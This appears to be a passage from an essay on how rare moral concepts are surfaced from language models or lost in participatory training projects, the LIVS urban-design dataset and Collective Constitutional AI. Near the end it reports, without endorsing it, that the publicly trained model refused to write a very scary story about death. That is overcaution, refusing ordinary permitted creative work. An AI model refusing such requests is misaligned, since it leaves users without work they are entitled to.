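The simplest way to find a rare concept is to ask the same question many times. If a concept appears in an answer with probability *p*, and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* answers is

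1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The reading times below assume 30-word answers and a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

| Probability per answer | Answers needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 3 minutes |
| 0.01 | 299 | 36 minutes |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 6 hours |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 60 hours |
| 0.00000173 (the secretary's rare answer after post-training) | about 1.7 million | about 3,500 hours |

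A patient researcher can therefore find a concept with a probability of 0.001, but someone who wants advice about a problem at work can't be expected to. Reading 2,995 answers, enough for a 95% chance of seeing the concept at least once, would take over 80 hours if they were as long as Llama 2's answers in the study by Lake and colleagues.

Somebody must also recognise the concept. A reader who notices it only half the time needs 5,990 answers for the same chance of finding it, and no number is enough for a reader who never notices it. The secretary might recognise it more readily than the researcher, but she is unlikely to read thousands of answers.

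Peter and colleagues happened to collect about enough answers to include rare ideas. With 3,200 answers from each model, an idea with a 0.001 probability of appearing in any one answer had a 96% chance of appearing at least once. But one or two mentions would not have made a topic, because the clustering program formed groups of at least 50 terms and the researchers discarded the few terms that fitted no topic. Their data may well contain rare ideas that nobody has read.

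Post-trained models can be extremely repetitive. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an experiment with 20 OpinionQA questions and five personas for each. In 57 of the 100 combinations, the model gave the same answer all 50 times. It could still give a different answer if sampled more, since an answer with a 5% probability fails to appear in 50 attempts about 8% of the time. Sampling can show that a model can produce a concept, but not finding the concept only puts an upper limit on how often the model is likely to produce it.

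### Concepts missing from the training text

More sampling won't help if the model never had a chance to learn the concept. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, argue that this problem affects much of the world. They compared the strength of 7,613 living languages with each language's presence in web pages, Wikipedia, language archives and AI datasets. They measured strength by number of speakers and by whether people still use the language and pass it on to their children. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little text on the platforms that matter most for training. Icelandic has only about 320,000 speakers but far more text per speaker.

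Khanna and Li classify about 27% of languages, or roughly 2,000, as "Invisible Giants", which have high vitality but little presence online. Many of these languages must be quite small, although Khanna and Li describe them as having millions of speakers. Their method counts vitality as high if a language scores above the median, which half of all languages do by definition. If each of those 3,800 languages had two million native speakers, they would have 7.6 billion in total. The gap between vitality and online presence is still real for languages like Javanese.

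Khanna and Li call the result hermeneutical injustice, because a model can't help people express ideas for which its training text has no words. One of their examples is isiZulu. If the isiZulu text in a training set has no terms for dinosaurs or evolution, a model will be of little use for discussing science in that language. This is a real harm, but the missing concepts are ones the model has learned in English. Surfacing faces a more serious problem when a community has a concept that appears in no text the model has read.

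The amount of text a language has online is only a rough guide to whether a model has learned a particular concept. Philosophers have written about *sunsum* in English, so a model might learn it without reading any Akan. Mabel Lincoln spoke English, the language with the most text, but many women who shared her understanding must never have been interviewed. Khanna and Li counted speakers and documents; they didn't test what a model can do with a particular concept. Their data make it plausible that many concepts are absent, but finding out which ones requires another kind of test.

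### Searching the corpus

Researchers can search a model's training text if its developers have published it. For *sunsum*, they would count the passages containing the word and read a sample, since some may be about a company or person with that name. They would also note whether the passages only define the concept or apply it to people's lives. They would then ask the model to apply the concept to a new case and have Akan speakers judge the answer.

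If the corpus has hundreds of good passages on a concept and the model applies it correctly when asked, the concept is latent. If the corpus has no such passages and the model can't apply the concept, it is almost certainly absent. A model that fails despite hundreds of passages would be the most interesting result, because adding more text might not help.

A search for a term will miss people who had the concept but used other words. For example, Lincoln's phrase "asked out of your clothes" doesn't contain "sexual" or "harassment". Researchers could search by meaning instead, using a program that finds passages similar to a description, but someone who understands such phrases would still have to read the results.

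Zhang and colleagues did a simple version of this for the names of US states. They counted how often each name appears in RedPajama, an open training corpus that stood in for Claude's unpublished training text. The counts closely matched the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet stated for the 50 names. This shows that the search is practical, but every model knows the states. Neither they nor Peter and colleagues searched a corpus for a moral concept.

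### A model that has read nothing after 1974

A corpus search can't show whether a model could work out a concept that nobody has named. Researchers could test this by training a model only on text written before the concept had a name. For sexual harassment, they might use text up to the end of 1974, a few months before the Cornell activists' press release. They would then describe what happened to Carmita Wood, to a waitress who depended on tips, and to a domestic worker, and ask the model what, if anything, the cases had in common.

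The model might answer that all three women had to put up with men's advances because they needed the income, and that their employers should be responsible for stopping it. It would then have described the concept without naming it. If its answer described only three rude men, the researchers could explain the idea and give it a fourth case. If it succeeded on that case, the concept would have been absent but learnable.

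Later text might contaminate the experiment through a misdated scan or a modern introduction to an old book. There is much less digital text from before 1975, so the model might fail just because it is weak. Questions of similar difficulty about ideas that were already common in 1974 would help check for this. Raters who have known the term "sexual harassment" all their lives may read it into a vague answer, so they should see the answers mixed with others from a model trained on later text, without knowing which model wrote each one.

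An easier version would use an existing model and a moral concept that was named after the model's training text ends. Researchers would collect descriptions of the experience from before the name spread, much as in the proposed test with ADHD diaries, and check whether the model groups them together. The models that Lake, Zhang, Peter and their colleagues tested were all trained on text written long after 1975, so their results can't show whether a model without that text could have picked out the pattern that the women at Cornell noticed.

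## Letting the public name the categories: an urban design dataset and Collective Constitutional AI

The women at Cornell found their concept by meeting and comparing what had happened to them. Two projects began training a model in a slightly similar way, by asking members of the public which ideas should count. Both published much of their process, so readers can trace some ideas from the people who proposed them to the trained model, and see where others dropped out.

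### From 634 concepts to six criteria

To build the Local Intersectional Visual Spaces dataset (*LIVS*), Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) worked for two years with 30 community organisations in Montreal, including a Congolese community centre, an LGBTQ+ centre and several women's groups. They wanted Stable Diffusion XL, a model that turns text into images, to draw public spaces that a wider range of people would find welcoming. Residents and planners could then use the pictures to discuss a new park or square.

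In six workshops, 28 people looked at pairs of photographs of real public spaces and described their reactions without being given a list to choose from. They came up with 634 concepts, including lighting, seating, signs in several languages and the presence of different kinds of people.

The project then merged similar concepts into 35 criteria. Eighteen participants in a further workshop and people in 34 interviews ranked and refined these into the final six: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. On average, each of the six stands for about 106 of the original concepts, compared with 63 expressions per value in Dynamic Moral Profiling.

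It isn't entirely clear who merged the criteria. The paper says that participants arrived at the six criteria by merging, voting and discussion. Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), also describes an analysis by the researchers before participants ranked the criteria. If most of the merging happened then, participants ranked 35 criteria that the researchers had put together. The thesis also says that the project chose criteria for their importance and local relevance, not only for how often people had mentioned them. That helps a rare concept, provided it was still recognisable among the 35.

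The paper shows the 634 concepts only as a word cloud and doesn't list the 35 criteria or any dropped concepts. But the definitions of the six criteria show some of the mergers. Seating went into comfort, and signs in several languages went into inclusivity. Safety covers freedom from "crime, hazards, or harassment", which people are supposed to recognise from features such as good lighting, clear views and protective barriers.

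Carmita Wood also put harassment next to safety hazards, to show that it was the employer's business. Here the grouping instead gives a woman who avoids a square because men bother her there the same criterion as someone worried about a broken railing, and a picture of the square with brighter lamps would count as an improvement for both.

Mushkani's thesis describes a related project on Montreal's streets that condensed residents' terms even further. In interviews, 28 residents used more than 600 adjectives, which the researchers reduced to accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. They wanted criteria that every group could interpret and that planners could act on. Using shared criteria makes the groups' ratings comparable, but it excludes any concept that only one group understands.

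### What the labels kept

Next, 18 people compared pairs of generated images. For each pair, the program picked three of the six criteria at random. The annotator moved a slider for each criterion towards the image that met it better, or left it in the middle to show no preference. After cleaning, 37,710 comparisons of 13,462 images remained.

The researchers trained the model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred output in each pair more likely and the other less likely. DPO needs one winner per pair, so they took a majority vote across the criteria. The sliders in this example are invented. They run from −1 for the left image to +1 for the right.

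| Criterion | Slider | Counts as a vote for |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | −0.1 | Left |
| Invitingness | −0.2 | Left |
| Inclusivity | +1.0 | Right |
| Label used in training | | Left |

Two weak preferences outvote a very strong one. Averaging the sliders would have given +0.23, so the right-hand image would have won. Either way, the model learns only which image won, not whether a bench or a sign was the reason.

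The training didn't use neutral judgments, because they favour neither image. These judgments were most common for diversity and inclusivity, and participants said that inclusivity was hard to judge from a picture. The two criteria therefore contributed less to the training, although they covered many of the concerns that had led the researchers to community organisations.

The concept of diversity had a further problem. Participants had mentioned the presence of different kinds of people, and the paper's definition of diversity includes the representation of different demographic groups. But the instructions told annotators to judge the space and disregard any people or animals in it. This may have been sensible, since image models often drew distorted figures, but it meant that annotators who followed the instructions couldn't rate an image higher for the people in it. Annotators could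 also write comments, but the training used only the sliders.

After the new model was trained, participants compared its images with the original model's. They preferred the new model 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times. (These figures add up to 2,100, the total given in the thesis, but the paper gives 2,200.) When participants had a preference, they chose the new model 70% of the time. The table shows what happened to three of the original concepts during the process.

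| Concept | Criterion | During labelling | In the new model's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seating | Comfort | Many clear preferences | Clearer and more plentiful seating |
| Signs in several languages | Inclusivity | Fewest clear preferences | Appeared inconsistently |
| Presence of different kinds of people | Diversity | Many neutral judgments, and an instruction to disregard people | Slightly more varied people in one published example |

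Ramps and tactile paving didn't appear reliably either. In one published example, a version of the model trained only on accessibility drew more stairs when prompted for a shopping mall with ramps.

Mushkani and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited ability to draw specialised details. The training method makes that hard to correct, because the annotators chose between images that Stable Diffusion had generated. If it can't draw tactile paving, neither image in a pair will contain any, so the annotators' choices can't reward it. The residents had supplied the concept, and the definition of accessibility included it, but the model would have needed pictures of tactile paving to learn to draw it.

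### Reading the neutral judgments

In his thesis, Mushkani lists several possible reasons why people were neutral about half the time. The criterion may not be visible in a picture, the two images may have different but equally good features, or the prompt may have been too vague to produce images that differ much. About 87% of the prompts came from GPT-4o, and these led to more neutral judgments than the ones participants had written.

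He also checked whether neutral judgments occurred only when the two images were very similar or badly drawn. For inclusivity and diversity, they remained common even when the images were distinct and of good quality. He takes this as a sign that people's values here are unsettled, which may be right. But two very different parks can both lack any sign of whom they welcome, and a resident with firm views about inclusion would then have no basis for choosing between them.

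Two participants showed no overall preference for the new model, and both had joined after the workshops that settled the criteria. The others may have learned in those workshops what to look for, although two people are far too few to establish this.

### Writing rules for a chatbot

Collective Constitutional AI involved the public in shaping a language model. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, and Anthropic ran the experiment in 2023, so the models are now of historical interest. It built on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares two possible answers using a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." The model's choices then guide its training. The list of principles is called a constitution, and Anthropic had written its own.

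In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 1,002 American adults took part through Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, except that people had to have read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The researchers provided 21 starting statements. Participants could vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass/unsure", and could add a statement after voting on 30.

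| Stage | What was left |
|---|---|
| Participants write statements and cast 38,252 votes | 1,127 statements |
| Researchers moderate the statements | 275 statements |
| Researchers select those with the most agreement | 95 separate ideas |
| Researchers merge similar ideas and rewrite them | 75 principles |

The largest loss came from moderation, which removed about three quarters of the statements. Most of the reasons were unobjectionable, such as duplication, nonsense, hatefulness and irrelevance to how a chatbot behaves. But the moderators also removed statements that were "too badly phrased to be understood", and whether a statement can be understood depends partly on the reader.

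In one published example, a participant wrote "Never sexually harass". The researchers expanded this to "The AI should never sexually harass users", and it became principle 10, which favours the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". The participant needed only three words because every moderator already knew the concept. In 1974 a waitress might have written, "It should say something when a man takes liberties because she needs the wages." A moderator who had never thought of this as a general problem could easily have removed her statement as unclear or irrelevant.

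The rewriting also changed the meaning. The original three words could have meant that the chatbot shouldn't make light of harassment by others. The final principle covers only how users see the chatbot's own behaviour.

### A statement that most voters don't understand

To select among the 275 statements, the researchers used a score that looks for agreement across different groups of voters. Polis first identifies groups of people who vote alike. In this case it found two, one nearly twice as large as the other. The score of a statement *s* is

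Score(s) = P(agree | first group) × P(agree | second group)

Each P is the estimated probability that a member of the group votes "agree". The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution scored 0.723. If both groups liked a statement equally, about 85% of each had to agree for it to reach that score, because 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.72. If one group was unanimous, 72.3% of the other had to agree. A bare majority in both groups would have scored only about 0.25, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule.

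Multiplying the two probabilities prevents a large group from imposing its views on a small one, as intended, because the small group can block a statement by voting against it. But the small group can't get its own statement adopted unless most of the large group agrees.

A "pass" counts against a statement just as a "disagree" does, because the formula uses only the share of voters who agree. In an invented example, both groups vote alike on three statements. The first is a familiar rule about being kind. The second is the waitress's, and 60% of voters pass because they don't see what it is about. The third is a rule that everyone understands and most people oppose.

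| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Pass | Score | Score without the passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Unfamiliar | 38% | 2% | 60% | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Opposed | 38% | 62% | 0% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Among people with an opinion, the waitress's statement is as popular as the one about kindness. But it gets the same score as the statement most people oppose, so it doesn't advance.

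Leaving out the passes would fix this example, but then a statement that three people understood and liked would get a perfect score even if everyone else passed. Some of those statements would be cranky or meaningless. When a statement has a high pass rate, it would be better to explain it to the voters, perhaps with a story about a waitress, and ask them to vote again. The Polis exercise had no such step, and Huang and colleagues suggest that letting participants deliberate could improve it.

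The researchers also say they didn't analyse which statements people tended to pass on, but they have published the votes, so anyone could look for statements with many passes, many agreements and few disagreements. There may not be many. The researchers scored how divided people were on each statement, and reducing the scores in proportion to passes only lowered the median from 0.25 to 0.23. People probably didn't pass very often on a typical statement, as you'd expect if the moderators had already removed the confusing ones.

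The researchers set the threshold at 0.723 by going down the ranking until they had 95 ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's constitution. They matched that number in case the training worked less well with a list of a different length. They had no theory of how much agreement a rule needs behind the threshold. If Anthropic's constitution had been longer, the public's list would have included more of its less popular ideas.

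### What got in and what didn't

Three people merged the statements independently and then settled their differences, but some distinctions still disappeared. One participant had written that the AI should be fair, and another that it must be "fair and impartial". The researchers kept only the second statement because they judged that it included the first. But many people think that fairness sometimes requires giving extra help to whoever is worse off, which is not impartial in the ordinary sense. After the merger, the constitution had no separate principle for that view.

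Most of the published examples of rejected statements are no great loss. They include proposals that AI should be an ordained minister and that it should not give advice. Two others contradict each other, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. These two came from the researchers' own starting list, and neither had enough support in both groups.

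Free-text proposals did bring in categories that the developers had left out. One principle favors the response with the "least jealousy towards humans", which developers probably wouldn't have thought of. Another favors responses that are accessible to people with disabilities and understanding of them, and it has no close counterpart in Anthropic's constitution. Both ideas are easy to understand, though, so a voter could agree with them at first sight.

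The developers' list covered cultures outside the West more fully than the public's did. Four of Anthropic's 58 principles concern people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures, while none of the public's 75 mentions them. The researchers had put respect for non-Western perspectives on the starting list, along with the needs of marginalised communities and the correction of historical injustices, but none of the three appears in the final constitution. These omissions are less surprising given that all the voters were American and a rule needed about 85% support. Akan moral concepts would have had a better chance of inclusion with a developer who had read some Ghanaian philosophy than in this vote.

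Huang and colleagues estimate that the two constitutions overlap by roughly half, though they had some trouble deciding what counts as an overlap. Anthropic's constitution had no principle on sexual harassment, so they counted its principle against responses that are "insulting, harassing, or hateful" as a borderline match. That seems fair for comparing two lists, but the activists at Cornell needed people to see that sexual harassment was more than a kind of insult.

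### The trained models

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did almost equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. They differed slightly in how harmful they seemed, equivalent to one model winning about 53% of comparisons, but the paper's text and its table contradict each other on which model did better.

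The clearest difference was on a test of social bias, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. The model with the public's constitution was less biased in all nine categories tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The new principle about disabled people may have contributed to that improvement, but it's hard to know how much, since bias fell in every category.

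On OpinionQA, the public's model matched Americans' opinions slightly less well than the other model, by two to three points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which doesn't answer polls the way people do. Training a model on the public's rules can therefore make it match the public's answers less well.

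It is unknown whether the new principles changed which moral concepts the model used. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any specific principle. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the public's model refused to write a very scary story about death, which is consistent with a principle that favours the least scary response. The other model began a story about a girl alone in a house.

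A more promising example concerns the invented word "squirbly". When a user remarked that the weather was squirbly, the public's model said that it didn't know the term and asked what the user meant. The other model said that it had no definition for the word but didn't ask for one. One of the public's principles is that the model should ask for clarification when it is unsure. Such a rule is familiar enough to win a vote, and it might help a user introduce a concept that would never win one. This is only one exchange, chosen to show a difference, but a researcher could repeat it with real terms from small communities.

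### Ontological flattening

In both projects, people could propose whatever they liked, and researchers then reduced the proposals to a form they could use for training. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, calls a harmful version of this "ontological flattening". An ontology here means the assumptions built into a system about what exists, what can be measured and what counts as evidence. Flattening turns meanings that depend on people's situation and history into a narrow technical category, which is then mistaken for a neutral description and is hard to challenge.

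He gives four conditions, all of which must hold. LIVS is one of his cases, but he doesn't apply the conditions to Collective Constitutional AI, so the last column of the table extends his argument.

| Condition | LIVS | Collective Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is contested or depends on context | Yes, for example safety | Yes, for example fairness |
| The system fixes it in a restricted category, measure or rule | Six criteria, then one winner per pair | 75 principles |
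| Disagreement, uncertainty or context is erased or becomes unavailable | Lost in training but kept in the dataset | Lost in training but kept in the published votes |
| The people affected can't effectively challenge or change the result | They helped choose the criteria, but their later authority is unclear | The paper describes no way for them to revise the principles |

Neither project is a clear case of flattening, mainly because of the third condition. A researcher who downloads the data can still find out that people disagreed or were unsure, but someone who only uses the model can't. Whether the projects flatten views therefore depends on whose access matters. For a person who lacks a concept, the model's output surely matters most.

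Mushkani also distinguishes outcome pluralism, or variety in what a system produces, from procedural pluralism, which concerns who has authority over its categories, evidence and later revision. A model could describe a street from six points of view, and all six descriptions could still rest on the assumption that accessibility is visible in a photograph. In Wood's case, a form with twenty reasons for quitting would have given more varied outcomes than a form with five. Procedural pluralism would have required New York State to let claimants challenge the list and to answer them.

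Mushkani separates consultation, where people can speak, from arrangements in which they share in designing the categories, can stop a release, or can appeal to a named person who must respond. Holding a workshop isn't enough to go beyond consultation, and many projects that call themselves participatory probably offer only consultation.

Mushkani led the LIVS project, and the other two cases in his paper are also his own work. He knows them well and has no obvious reason to exaggerate their faults. But nobody independent has checked whether his account fits them, and he acknowledges that he may have chosen cases that suit his argument. He also says that the framework he proposes for auditing such projects has not been validated.

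### Whether a trainable system can do without few categories

An engineer might object that nobody can train a model on 634 criteria, and LIVS provides some support for this. In early trials, participants found it hard to judge even six criteria at once, so the final version showed three. The comparisons offered at most about 113,000 judgments on single criteria, or nearly 19,000 for each of the six. Spread over 634 concepts, that would have been about 178 each. Criteria with a larger number of clear judgments also tended to improve more, so most of the 634 would probably have had no noticeable effect on the images.

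The argument is weaker against keeping the 35 intermediate criteria, which would have had about 3,200 judgments each. It also doesn't apply to every method. Constitutional AI can train on 75 principles, and Modular Pluralism uses a community's own writing without a list of concepts.

Mushkani largely accepts the engineer's point. He agrees that computation requires simplification, and considers it acceptable if the system has a limited purpose, its designers explain their choices and record known alternatives and dissent, and the people affected can appeal or have the categories revised. He also suggests technical changes that would preserve more information, such as learning preferences on each criterion separately or training a model to reproduce how often people were neutral.

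Recording dissent wouldn't by itself change the model's answers. If the waitress's statement is in an appendix, a secretary who asks the chatbot about her boss will get the same answer as before. The record is useful to whoever revises the categories, because it shows that 38% of voters agreed with a statement that most of the others didn't understand.

It also covers only dissent that somebody has put into words. The right to have categories revised is more useful here because it has no deadline. A group that found a name for its experience a year later could still ask for a new category.

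Huang and colleagues mention an alternative that would keep minority statements in the training. They could have used every statement in proportion to its score, instead of dropping those below a threshold. In the invented example above, the waitress's statement would then guide about a sixth as many comparisons as the one about kindness. The model would also be trained on rules that contradict each other and, occasionally, on one that requires it to be an ordained minister. They didn't try this method, and moderators would still have to approve the waitress's statement before it could be used.

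The researchers could still measure the losses in LIVS directly. They could show the 28 workshop participants their original concepts alongside the six definitions, and ask which concepts they no longer recognise in the definitions. They could then check whether the missing concepts came mostly from particular groups, such as disabled people or recent immigrants. This would take an evening or two, and would show whether the merging mostly removed repetition or removed things that only a few people in the room knew about.
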